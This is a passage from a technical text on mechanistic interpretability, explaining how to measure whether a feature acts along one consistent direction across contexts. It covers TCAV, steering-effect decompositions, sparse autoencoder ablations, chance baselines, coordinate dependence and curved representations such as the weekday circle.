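An earlier use of gradients, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), keeps only their signs. Been Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to find out whether an image classifier relies on a concept that people understand, such as stripes when it recognises zebras. One trains a linear probe to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. The probe's weight vector $v$, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector. Then one takes the classifier's zebra output as the feature $f$ and computes its gradient at many photographs of zebras. The TCAV score is the fraction of them on which a small step along $v$ raises the output:

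$$T = \frac1n\,\#\{\,i : \nabla f(h_i)\cdot v > 0\,\}.$$

This score compares every gradient with a vector from outside the feature, unlike the mean pairwise cosine. It discards almost all information about the angle. If every gradient lies 89 degrees from $v$, the score is 1, although the mean cosine with $v$ is only 0.017. For the two-ReLU function and $v=(1,1)$, the score is 1 over the three active quadrants, even though two of the gradients are perpendicular to each other.

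The opposite problem arises with a linear feature, which has the same gradient on every input. $T$ is then either 0 or 1 for any $v$ that isn't perpendicular to that gradient, including a random one. A high score is therefore weak evidence until one compares it with the scores of random vectors.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) applied the test to several kinds of probe trained on ResNet50 for the general concept "dog". ResNet50 is an image classifier with 1,000 classes, 117 of which are dog breeds. A small step along the dog direction raised the predictions for dog classes about 70% of the time, and the probes' scores were strongly correlated across classes. According to the paper, this suggests that all the probes captured the concept to some degree.

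On the other 30% or so, the same step did not raise the prediction. The score alone can't distinguish gradients that pointed strongly against the dog direction from ones that were nearly perpendicular to it, but a histogram of the cosines could. Some failures may also occur because the classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so a step that raises the probability of poodles can lower that of beagles.

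## Scores from a feature's effect on the output

The same push can have different effects in different contexts, as the dog direction in ResNet50 showed. Researchers can examine these effects more closely in language models, because a push at one activation changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. The softmax then turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

A small push $v$ at the activation $h$ changes the logits by about $Jv$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian, with one row per token and one column per coordinate of $h$. It varies between contexts because the later layers combine $h$ with the rest of the text. A researcher can fix the push and compare its effects, or fix the desired effect and compare the pushes that best produce it. The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose there are only two tokens and two coordinates, and two contexts have the Jacobians

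$$J_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In both contexts, the push $(1,0)$ raises the first logit by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. But the first logit rises fastest along the first row of the Jacobian, which is $(1,0)$ in one context and $(1,5)$ in the other, and these have a cosine of only 0.20. Transposing both matrices makes their first rows identical, but the push $(1,0)$ then has the effect $(1,0)$ in one context and $(1,5)$ in the other.

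### From a push to a concept's probability

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, represent a concept by a set of tokens. For refusal, the set would include "cannot" and "won't". They measure how strongly the model expresses the concept by the total probability of the tokens in the set. This is $r\cdot p$, where $p$ is the vector of token probabilities and $r$ has a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other. With the rest of the text held fixed, $r\cdot p$ is a function of $h$, so it is a feature in the sense used so far.

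The effect of a push on this feature follows in three steps. The push changes the logits by about $Jv$. The softmax then changes the probabilities by

$$\Delta p \approx FJv, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

Taking the dot product with $r$, and writing $x = Jv$ for the logit changes, gives

$$r\cdot\Delta p \approx \sum_y p_y r_y x_y - \Big(\sum_y p_y r_y\Big)\Big(\sum_y p_y x_y\Big) = \mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv).$$

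This is the covariance between belonging to the set and the change in logit, when one draws tokens with the probabilities $p$. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$r\cdot\Delta p \approx \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv).$$

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

- Capacity, $\sigma_p(Jv)$, is large if the push changes the logits of likely tokens by different amounts. A push that raises every logit equally has zero capacity and leaves the probabilities as they were.
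- Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r)$, depends on the context and the concept but not on the push. Because $r$ contains only zeros and ones, it equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q = r\cdot p$ is the concept's current probability. It is 0.5 at $q=0.5$ and about 0.03 at $q = 0.001$.
- Alignment, the correlation, runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the push raises the logits of the concept's tokens more than those of their competitors.

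For example, let three tokens have the probabilities $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, let the concept consist of the second token, and let a push change the logits by $(2,1,0)$. The concept's logit rises, but its probability falls at a rate of 0.09 per unit of push, because the logit of the most likely token rises more. The alignment is −0.25. In a context with the probabilities $(0.1, 0.3, 0.6)$, the same logit changes raise the concept's probability at a rate of 0.15, with an alignment of 0.49. The Jacobian could be identical in both contexts, so a change in the competing tokens' probabilities can reverse the effect of a push.

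Shafran and Geva tested capacity, responsiveness and alignment using one fixed steering vector per concept, computed in the usual way from texts that express the concept and neutral texts. They applied the vectors for 50 concepts in 16,000 passages of web text and sorted the cases by whether each factor fell in its top or bottom quarter. The concept's probability rose 84% less when capacity was low, and 95% less when responsiveness was low, than when all three factors were high. When alignment was low, the probability could fall instead of rising.

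The three factors multiply to the first-order effect by definition, so this kind of pattern had to appear wherever the approximation holds. How often a factor is low under a fixed push is more informative. Exactly one factor was low in 26–31% of the sorted cases, depending on the model.

The effect can change even within one short text. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push along the direction for "green" has the highest capacity at the final word, but its alignment there is only 0.14. At the word "green", seven positions earlier, the alignment is 0.88, and the first-order effect on the probability that the text continues with "green" is 3.2 times as large as at the final word.

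### The best direction in each context

Shafran and Geva then fixed the desired effect and asked which push achieves it best. Let $S = J^\top F J$, so that $v^\top S v$ is the squared capacity of $v$. (The paper calls this matrix $G$, which already stands for the gradient outer product matrix here.) Their locally best direction is

$$v^* \propto (S+\lambda I)^{-1} J^\top F r.$$

The formula is the solution to a regression that chooses $v$ so that the logit changes $Jv$ predict as well as possible which tokens belong to the concept's set, with more weight on likely tokens. The small number $\lambda$, set to 0.0001, penalises long vectors and keeps the calculation stable. Without it, $v^*$ would be the push with the highest alignment.

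The last part of the formula, $J^\top F r$, is the gradient of the concept's expression with respect to $h$, the vector that the procedure in the previous section would have collected. The gradient is the direction that raises the concept most for a change to $h$ of a given length. Multiplying it by the inverse matrix gives the direction that raises the concept most for a given overall change in the output, if we ignore $\lambda$.

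The 50 concepts included expressions of trust and geographic locations. Another language model completed 304 openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once neutrally. A concept's token set was every token that appeared in its completions but never in the neutral ones. Shafran and Geva tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B at five depths, from 20% to 95% of the way through each model. At each depth, they computed $v^*$ at up to 16 token positions in each of eight neutral texts, then took the cosines between the resulting vectors.

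In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across contexts. They grew more similar with depth and were closer to each other than to the directions for other concepts, but the cosine similarity between contexts stayed below 0.2 in most of the models.

A cosine of 0.2 is still far above chance in spaces with thousands of dimensions. If 0.2 is the mean over all pairs, the identity from the second section implies that the best directions have a mean cosine of about 0.45 with their average direction.

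Directions with a low cosine might nevertheless have similar effects, so Shafran and Geva also moved each direction to other contexts. They took the best direction $v_j^*$ from a donor context $j$, measured its alignment in a recipient context $i$, and divided by the alignment of the recipient's own best direction:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Corr}_{p_i}(r, J_i v_j^*)}{\mathrm{Corr}_{p_i}(r, J_i v_i^*)}.$$

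(The paper prints $v_i^*$ in both places, but its description makes clear that the numerator uses the donor's direction.) The ratio averaged less than 0.1 in early layers and reached at most about 0.4 in later layers.

### Whether the best directions really differ

Shafran and Geva conclude that the direction that best promotes a concept depends strongly on the context. The cosines alone are weak evidence for this, because the formula divides by the output's sensitivity. A tiny difference between two gradients along a direction that hardly affects the output becomes a large difference between the two best directions.

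For example, suppose two contexts have the same diagonal matrix $S$, with diagonal entries 1 and 0.001, and their gradients are $(0.1, 0.001)$ and $(0.1,-0.001)$. The gradients are almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9998. But if we ignore $\lambda$, the best directions are $(0.1, 1)$ and $(0.1,-1)$, which have a cosine of −0.98.

Most of the space in these models consists of such insensitive directions. The median participation ratio of $S$ was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the number of dimensions. The equation solver may limit the problem somewhat, because it stops after at most 32 steps, so the weakest directions have little chance to build up.

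The transfer test would show that the disagreement in the example is false, because each direction keeps 82% of the local alignment when moved to the other context, despite the cosine of −0.98. The measured ratio of 0.4 or less is therefore better evidence of context dependence than the cosines.

But the inversion can also lower the transfer ratio. Suppose the first context is again the donor, with its best direction $(0.1, 1)$. The recipient has the same gradient, $(0.1, 0.001)$, but responds equally to both coordinates, so $S$ is the identity matrix. The direction's large second coordinate has little unrelated effect on the output in the donor, but a large one in the recipient. The transferred direction therefore keeps only 11% of the local alignment, whereas the donor's gradient would have kept all of it.

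The low transfer ratios show that directions tuned to one context work poorly in another, but other directions might transfer well. One could test this by transferring the plain gradients, or a direction averaged over several donors, and computing the same ratio.

The token sets may also add to the disagreement. A token enters a set if it occurs in the concept's completions and never in the neutral ones, so a set can contain incidental words and miss common words that help to express the concept. All tokens in a set count equally in $r$, but because of the weighting by $p$, the few that are likely at a given position largely determine the best direction there. For a set of geographic words, these might be city names after "She flew to" and mountain names after "They climbed". The best directions could then differ because the model has to produce different words, even if it represents the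 concept along one direction.

Shafran and Geva used neutral texts because even random directions align with a concept in texts that already express it. The cosines therefore describe contexts where the concept is mostly absent and its tokens tend to be unlikely. Activation differences and the gradients of autoencoder features draw on inputs where the concept is present, and its direction could be more consistent there than in neutral texts.

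### Removing one feature in many contexts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of removing a sparse autoencoder feature in different contexts. If the feature has the value $z$ and the decoder vector $d$, removing it subtracts $zd$ from the reconstructed activation, so the change at that layer has the same direction in every context. They run the rest of the model with and without the feature and take the difference in logits. Both runs start from the autoencoder's reconstruction, which keeps its errors out of the comparison.

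The alignment score is the mean pairwise cosine of these logit changes across 8 to 64 contexts per feature. Hoang and colleagues count a feature as acting along one direction if its score is at least 0.80. They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, after layer 12, using three autoencoders (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka Batch TopK) with about 65,000 features each. The autoencoders differ in how they keep most features at zero.

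One group of features came from four tasks that the model has to solve from the prompt. In one task, the prompt contains a random sequence of words and later repeats the start of it, and the model has to output the word that came next the first time. Hoang and colleagues kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. The other group came from prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of", where a search procedure had picked out features useful for changing which country the model outputs.

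Features that missed the 0.80 threshold were checked for other patterns, including opposite directions on one axis and several separate directions, which were the first two artificial cases in the second section.

| Features | Number tested | One direction | One axis, both signs | Several directions | A few dimensions | Diffuse or no clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tasks, all autoencoders | 239 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 233 |
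| City facts, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| City facts, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 0 | 11 | 424 | 718 |
| City facts, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 530 | 1,211 |

In the first row's total of 239, a feature is counted once for each task in which it qualified. Only 25 of the 10,632 factual features, or 0.2%, passed the test. Sign flips and mixtures of a few separate directions were about as rare, so they explain almost none of the failures. Between 14% and 36% of the factual features had effects that stayed within a few dimensions, a much larger share than among the features from the prompt tasks.

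Low scores are expected on the prompt tasks, because a feature that helps the model copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. The features clearly contributed to the tasks. In a task where the model learns from the prompt which label goes with which words, removing nine TopK features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing equally active random sets left it at 93.6% on average. A low output score therefore doesn't mean that a feature's role changes between contexts.

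The threshold of 0.80 is also strict. It corresponds to a resultant length of about 0.9, and a feature with a score of 0.6 would fail even though its effects share a strong common direction. Hoang and colleagues report the number of features in each category but not the distribution of scores, so readers can't tell how many features came close to the threshold.

The score also treats all logits alike, however unlikely their tokens are. Adding the same constant to every logit can raise the score, even though it leaves the softmax output unchanged. For example, the logit changes $(1,-1,0)$ and $(-1,1,0)$ are exact opposites, but adding 10 to every entry gives $(11,9,10)$ and $(9,11,10)$, which have a cosine of 0.99. Effects on very unlikely tokens can also misleadingly lower the score if they vary between contexts. Subtracting the probability-weighted mean from each logit change and weighting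 tokens by their probability would avoid both problems. The covariance of Shafran and Geva does this, but here one would have to choose a common set of weights for all contexts.

### Averaging over contexts

A third approach looks for directions whose effects remain after averaging. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) compute the Jacobian from a middle layer's activation to the final layer's activations at the same and all later positions. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix $\bar J$ per layer. If a token's vector in the model's final matrix is $u$, its "Jacobian lens" vector at that layer is $\bar J^\top u$. In a single context, $J^\top u$ is the gradient of $u\cdot h_{\text{final}}$, which is the token's logit apart from a final normalisation. A lens vector is therefore an average of gradients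 that have not been rescaled to equal length.

The method averages over prompts because a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how that prompt uses the word. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Swapping the chosen item's lens vector for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

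Gurnee and colleagues also built ordinary concept vectors from activations and split each into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part made up 6–7% of a vector's squared length. Swapping that part succeeded in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder at the same length succeeded in 5%. So one fixed vector per token can have a fairly dependable effect, at least across prompts that all ask for a one-word answer.

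This result is compatible with the low cosines that Shafran and Geva found, because an average gradient can be useful even if the individual gradients disagree a lot. Suppose a token's gradients have equal lengths and a mean pairwise cosine of 0.2 over many contexts. Their average has a mean cosine of about 0.45 with them, so a small step along it raises the token's logit, on average, about 45% as fast as a step along each context's own gradient. A step about 2.2 times as long would make up the difference, provided its side effects are tolerable. The lens vectors also concern single tokens and involve no inverse matrix, which removes two possible sources of disagreement.

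The lens also works badly in early layers, where Shafran and Geva found nearly perpendicular directions. Gurnee and colleagues describe its output in roughly the first third of the model as noisy and largely uninterpretable. Either gradients that mostly cancel or errors that build up during backpropagation would produce such noise. *R-Lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) changes the rules for backpropagation to reduce these errors and reports clearer results in early layers, which suggests that disagreement between contexts is not the whole explanation.

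Attempts to reproduce the lens have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and describes the lens as likely to be useful but limited. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the lens did worse on one measure in all 11 layers tested than applying the final matrix directly to the middle layers. That test averaged over at most 150 sequences, compared with 1,000 prompts in the original.

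The lens results don't contradict those of Hoang and colleagues, because the two studies choose their directions differently. Gurnee and colleagues construct vectors from their average effect on the output, which favours consistent effects. Hoang and colleagues use features that an autoencoder learned for reconstructing activations, and select them by when they are active or whether they help to change a fact. Consistent effects are rare among those features, but this is weak evidence of how many consistent directions the model has. To compare the two studies directly, one could push along a lens vector in many contexts and compute the mean pairwise cosine of the logit changes.

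## What different values of the score mean

From here on, "score" means the mean pairwise cosine, $c$, unless otherwise stated. A score of 0.2 is far below the cutoff that Hoang and colleagues chose but far above chance, so whether it counts as high or low depends on the comparison. It also depends on the coordinates used to measure the angles.

### From 1 to below 0

If the score is near 1, one vector describes the feature's direction well on all or nearly all the sampled inputs. A score of 0.96 can mean that every direction lies about 11 degrees from the average, or that 99% of the directions are identical and 1% point exactly the opposite way. In the second case, a steering vector would have the opposite effect on one input in a hundred, and only the lowest cosines would reveal this. A high score also doesn't show whether the shared direction belongs to the property or to something that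 changes along with it, such as an answer letter. Some features score 1 by construction.

If each direction is a shared component plus independent noise, the score is the fraction of its squared length that comes from the shared component. For example, a score of 0.3 means that the shared component accounts for 30% of the squared length, and a typical direction lies about 57 degrees from the average. But a mixture of separate directions can give the same score.

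A score near 0 means that the directions have almost no signed component in common. They may still lie along a single line, with half of them pointing the opposite way, so it is worth computing the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ before concluding that the feature has no consistent axis.

With many inputs, the score cannot be strongly negative. Since $R^2$ is at least 0, the identity that links $R$ and $c$ gives

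$$c \ge -\frac{1}{n-1},$$

which is −0.01 for 100 inputs. A score at this floor means that the unit vectors cancel exactly, and one should check whether someone has centred them. The mean cosine *between* two groups of inputs can go down to −1. If it is −0.8, the property moves the activation in nearly opposite directions in the two groups, and no single steering vector will suit both.

### What chance produces

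Two independent random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0. If we rotate the space so that one of the vectors lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other unit vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square has an average of $1/d$, and the standard deviation of the cosine is $1/\sqrt d$. For $d = 4{,}096$ this is 0.016.

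A mean over many pairs varies much less. The pairwise cosines of independent random directions are uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of their mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d\,n(n-1)}}.$$

For 200 inputs in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the score under chance is 0.00011. A score of 0.001 would be nine standard deviations above chance, even though the shared component would make up only a thousandth of the squared length. Such a score is statistically significant but too small to matter for most purposes.

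Unsigned scores have different chance levels from signed ones. The mean squared cosine of random directions is $1/d$. The largest eigenvalue is at least $1/n$ for any $n$ vectors, because at most $n$ eigenvalues are non-zero and they add up to 1. With 200 inputs, the largest eigenvalue is therefore at least 0.005, which is about twenty times $1/d$ when $d$ is about 4,000.

The formula for the standard deviation applies only to random directions. To estimate the uncertainty of a score well above 0, one should resample the inputs rather than the pairs, because the 19,900 cosines come from only 200 directions.

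### Baselines from real activations

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. In a small network trained on images of digits, Cain (2026, *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*) found that the variance of hidden activations ranged from about 0.015 along the weakest principal direction to 36.6 along the strongest. Differences between unrelated inputs therefore lie mostly along a few strong directions, and their cosines are typically much larger than those of random vectors. If the covariance matrix of the differences has a participation ratio of $P$, the typical size of a cosine is roughly $1/\sqrt P$, compared with $1/\sqrt d$ for random vectors. With $P = 50$ it is 0.14, nine times the figure for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

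One can build a baseline from the activations themselves by flipping the sign of each activation difference with probability one half, recomputing the score, and repeating this a few hundred times. The flips preserve the lengths and strong directions of the differences and remove only the consistent order within the pairs. If the original score is no higher than most of the recomputed scores, there is no evidence of a shared signed direction. Differences between randomly chosen inputs provide a similar baseline.

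Shuffled pairs are a stricter baseline. Most of the agreement that Fournier and colleagues measured for factual relations remained after the pairs were shuffled. Gradients have no pairs to shuffle, so their baseline has to come from unrelated features at the same layer.

A score well above the shuffled baseline may still reflect an effect that any change of wording would have. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) checked for this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, using weather as a control property. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a language model whose average activations for the seven days of the week form a ring in calendar order. Adding a time of day to a sentence about Monday shifted the activation slightly around the ring, towards Sunday for early times and towards Tuesday for late ones. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size, so the shifts from adding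 a time don't by themselves show that the ring encodes time.

### How coordinates change the score

Changing the units along one axis can change the cosine between two vectors, even though nothing else about the feature has changed. The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Stretching the first axis threefold turns them into $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, whose cosine is $8/10 = 0.8$.

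Every invertible linear change of coordinates preserves exact collinearity, but not other angles. If $v = ku$, then $Av = kAu$ for any matrix $A$, so a score of exactly 1 remains 1. Two vectors that aren't collinear can end up at any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees. An invertible map can send any set of linearly independent vectors to any other such set of the same size. Given 200 linearly independent differences in 4,096 dimensions, one map makes every pairwise cosine 0.99 and another makes them all 0. Maps tailored to the data like this are extreme, but milder ones can also change the score enough to matter.

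Cain applied an invertible matrix to the last hidden layer of trained image classifiers and its inverse to the weights that followed, which left the predictions unchanged. In a network that classified digits, the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. In a network that classified small colour photographs, a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the cosines by 0.08 on average and changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the images.

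Inside a language model, there is less freedom to transform the activations and have the next weights undo the change. The model's normalisation steps divide each activation by a measure of its size, so the next weights can't simply undo a map that rescales different activations by different factors. A rotation preserves the sizes, but it also preserves the cosines. This is some reason to prefer ordinary cosines in the middle layers, although it doesn't prove that equal steps in two directions are equally important.

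A linear change of coordinates affects gradients and activation differences in opposite ways. If $h' = Ah$, with $A$ invertible, a difference $v$ becomes $Av$. The feature as a function of the new coordinates is $f(A^{-1}h')$, so by the chain rule its gradient $g$ becomes $A^{-\top}g$. The product $g\cdot v$, which approximates how much a small step $v$ changes the feature, stays the same. For example, the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a cosine of 0. Stretching the first axis threefold turns them into $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ if they are differences, with a cosine of 0.8, and into $(1/3,1)$ and $(1/3,-1)$ if they are gradients, with a cosine of −0.8. If a feature has a higher score for its differences than for its gradients, the gap may therefore come from the choice of coordinates alone.

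A preferred inner product would remove this ambiguity. The causal inner product does so for token vectors, and whitening is the usual choice for activations. It multiplies each activation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so that every direction has a variance of 1. Cosines between whitened differences don't depend on the original coordinates. For gradients, the matching formula is

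$$\frac{g_i^\top\Sigma\, g_j}{\sqrt{g_i^\top\Sigma\, g_i}\,\sqrt{g_j^\top\Sigma\, g_j}},$$

and this is the correlation, over the data, between the readings $g_i\cdot h$ and $g_j\cdot h$. If it is 0.9, two gradients give nearly the same ranking of real activations, even if they differ a lot in directions where activations hardly vary.

Whitening arguably replaces one arbitrary choice with another, because the covariance depends on which texts or images are sampled. It also enlarges the directions with the least variance the most, and these may contain mainly noise or have no effect on the output. It needs a lot of data, since 200 inputs cannot determine a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions. Cain offers whitening as one possible convention. A sensible compromise is to report both the ordinary and the whitened score, and to treat a conclusion that holds for only one of them as a result of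 the choice of coordinates.

### Finding the cause of a low score

A score can be low because of noise, several separate directions, a curved representation or a badly defined concept.

**Noise.** If the directions share a component that independent noise obscures, averaging will recover it. Split the inputs at random into two halves of $m$ inputs each, and compare the halves' average unit vectors. By the identities for $R$, their cosine is about

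$$\frac{mc}{1+(m-1)c}.$$

For a feature with a score of only 0.05, the cosine between the average directions of the two halves is 0.84 with 100 inputs in each half and 0.98 with 1,000. Without a shared component, the cosine tends to stay near 0 however many inputs there are. A mixture of separate directions can also produce a high cosine, so a high cosine shows only that the average is reliable.

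Matching inputs more closely can remove some of the noise before any averaging. Gupta and colleagues took passages of web text that ended in a weekday and projected the activations onto the plane of the ring. Activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. They then ended every passage with each of the seven days and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23, because the preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together. If the scatter behaves like independent noise, the coherence $C$ of Monday-to-Tuesday differences in this plane is about 0.5 when the two days come from different passages and nearly 0.9 when they come from the same one.

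**Several separate directions.** A large second eigenvalue or a histogram with several peaks suggests a mixture of directions, as in the two-axis case earlier. One can confirm this by clustering the directions on half of the inputs and computing the score within each cluster on the other half. Using the same inputs for both steps would be misleading because clustering algorithms find groups even in noise. The evidence is stronger if something known in advance, such as the language of the prompt, predicts an input's cluster.

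**A curved representation.** Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly around a circle and the concept is "one day later". Each step from one day to the next points about 51 degrees away from the previous step. The seven steps lead back to the start, so they add up to zero, which gives $R = 0$ and a score of $-1/6$. The two non-zero eigenvalues are both 0.5, the same as for two perpendicular directions. Plotting the directions in the plane of the two leading eigenvectors, each labeled with its day, distinguishes the two cases. On a circle, the direction turns by the same amount from each day to the next.

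The concept "Tuesday instead of Monday" could have a high score on the same circle, because it involves only one of the seven steps and Gupta and colleagues found that the circle's orientation stays mostly the same across contexts. So a low score for "one day later" doesn't mean the model represents the days inconsistently.

**A badly defined concept** can lower the score, because the labels may not match the distinction that the model makes. In the Othello model described earlier, probes worked far better for "mine" and "yours" than for black and white. If that model represents ownership along a fixed direction, the difference between a black and a white stone reverses whenever the other player is to move. The score for "black" would then be near 0 over a balanced sample, while $\lambda_1$ would be near 1. To test for this problem, one can change the definition and check whether the score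 rises on inputs that weren't used to choose the new one. When people label the examples, their disagreements also show where the concept is vague, and one can recompute the score without the disputed examples.

### Features that need more than one dimension

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of features that single directions cannot capture. A cloud of points in a plane may just be two simpler features combined. The paper calls the cloud separable if some rotation makes its two coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names. The cloud is a mixture if it splits into parts that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes makes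 it separable or a mixture.

Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each:

- The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. On a circle it is high at every rotation, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.
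- The $\epsilon$-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a straight line. The half-width of the band is $\epsilon$ times the points' root-mean-square distance from the line.

An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Engels and colleagues looked for candidate features by grouping the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combination of the separability and mixture indices. The days had a separability index of 0.95 and a mixture index of 0.475 at $\epsilon = 0.1$. For points spread evenly around a perfect circle, the mixture index would be about 0.22.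 The higher value for the days fits the researchers' observation that the activations cluster at seven spots with nothing between them.

The circles also influenced the models' answers. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B correctly answered about 60% of questions like "Two days from Monday is" and at least 87% of similar questions about months. Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the day or month to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They found few other interpretable features of this kind and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

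### Building circles from single directions

The vectors for the twelve months could lie on a circle even if each month had its own one-dimensional feature with a fixed vector. The December feature would then add the same vector in every context, and the circle would appear only when someone plotted all the months together.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed how training can produce this arrangement. They trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of text. Each word had one fixed vector by design, but the vectors for the months still formed a circle, because neighbouring months occur together more often than distant ones. A linear decoder could recover which months were present, explaining 98% of the variance. When the autoencoder had more dimensions, the month vectors became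 nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, also derive the circle from the fact that how often two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them. But the circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, so co-occurrence between months can't be the full explanation. They attribute the remaining circle to a hidden variable underlying the co-occurrences. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the argument to other symmetries, including one that arranges musical chords in the circle of fifths.

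Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the claim that activations are sums of a few one-dimensional features with fixed directions. They prove that if this is true and the data meet some conditions, larger autoencoders should keep the most common features of smaller ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 entries had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 entries. This is evidence that many dictionary entries are stable, but it does not rule out curves, because autoencoders of different sizes might divide a curve at the same places.

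Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that curved shapes are a better basic unit than directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for ages, temperatures and colours lay along smooth curves or surfaces, and moving an activation gradually from one value to another changed the output gradually. Autoencoders covered these shapes with many overlapping features, each responding to part of a shape. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one feature that responds to cold weather, at one end of the temperature curve, and another that responds to extreme heat, at the other. Every autoencoder feature scores 1 at its own layer, so a score of 1 there is not evidence against a curve.

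The two sides make different predictions about the gaps between known values. If the weekday circle is a continuous feature, positions between Monday and Tuesday should occur on some inputs and have intermediate effects. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports this view, reporting that distances along fitted curves match distances between the resulting output distributions. Gupta and colleagues saw the output change smoothly when they moved the activation around the ring at layer 28, close to the output. At layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between, as expected from seven separate states.

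They also looked for inputs that fill the gaps, and found none that did so systematically. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between times of day lay outside the plane of the weekdays. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by at most about a minute, while a step of the same length in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that expressed doubt between two days mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the ring rather than around it.

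A model may not calculate with a circle even when one exists. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. They copied part of the activation from such questions into ordinary addition problems. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never named a month. This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, because the position on the circle can identify the starting month even if the model doesn't add by moving around the circle.

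For weekdays, the 2026 evidence favours seven fixed points over a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete, so networks may represent colours or temperatures differently. A continuous shape can also be reducible. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to judge the relative positions of American cities, and it arranged them as a map. Two fixed directions, one for each coordinate, were enough to read off a city's position. With only those two directions kept, accuracy was 93%, compared with 98% for the full network. Removing them cut accuracy to 22%.

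An alignment score can't show whether the weekdays are seven fixed points or samples from a continuous circle, because in both cases "one day later" scores −1/6 and "Tuesday instead of Monday" can score close to 1. To tell which is right, we have to intervene between the known points and test inputs that might fall there.

### Whether a universal cutoff is defensible

No single cutoff works for every feature, layer and model. Unless the directions are exactly collinear, the score changes with the choice of coordinates, and the score that unrelated directions get depends on the data.

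A cutoff can be reasonable for a specific purpose. If the gradients have equal length, a score of about 0.25 means that a small push along one fixed direction can work, on average, half as well as a push along each input's own gradient. That is enough if half the effect is acceptable. Claiming that a relation such as "capital of" has its own direction requires a score clearly higher than the score for shuffled pairs, even if both are small. No cutoff on the mean cosine can show that a feature has only one direction.

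## How the choice of inputs changes the score

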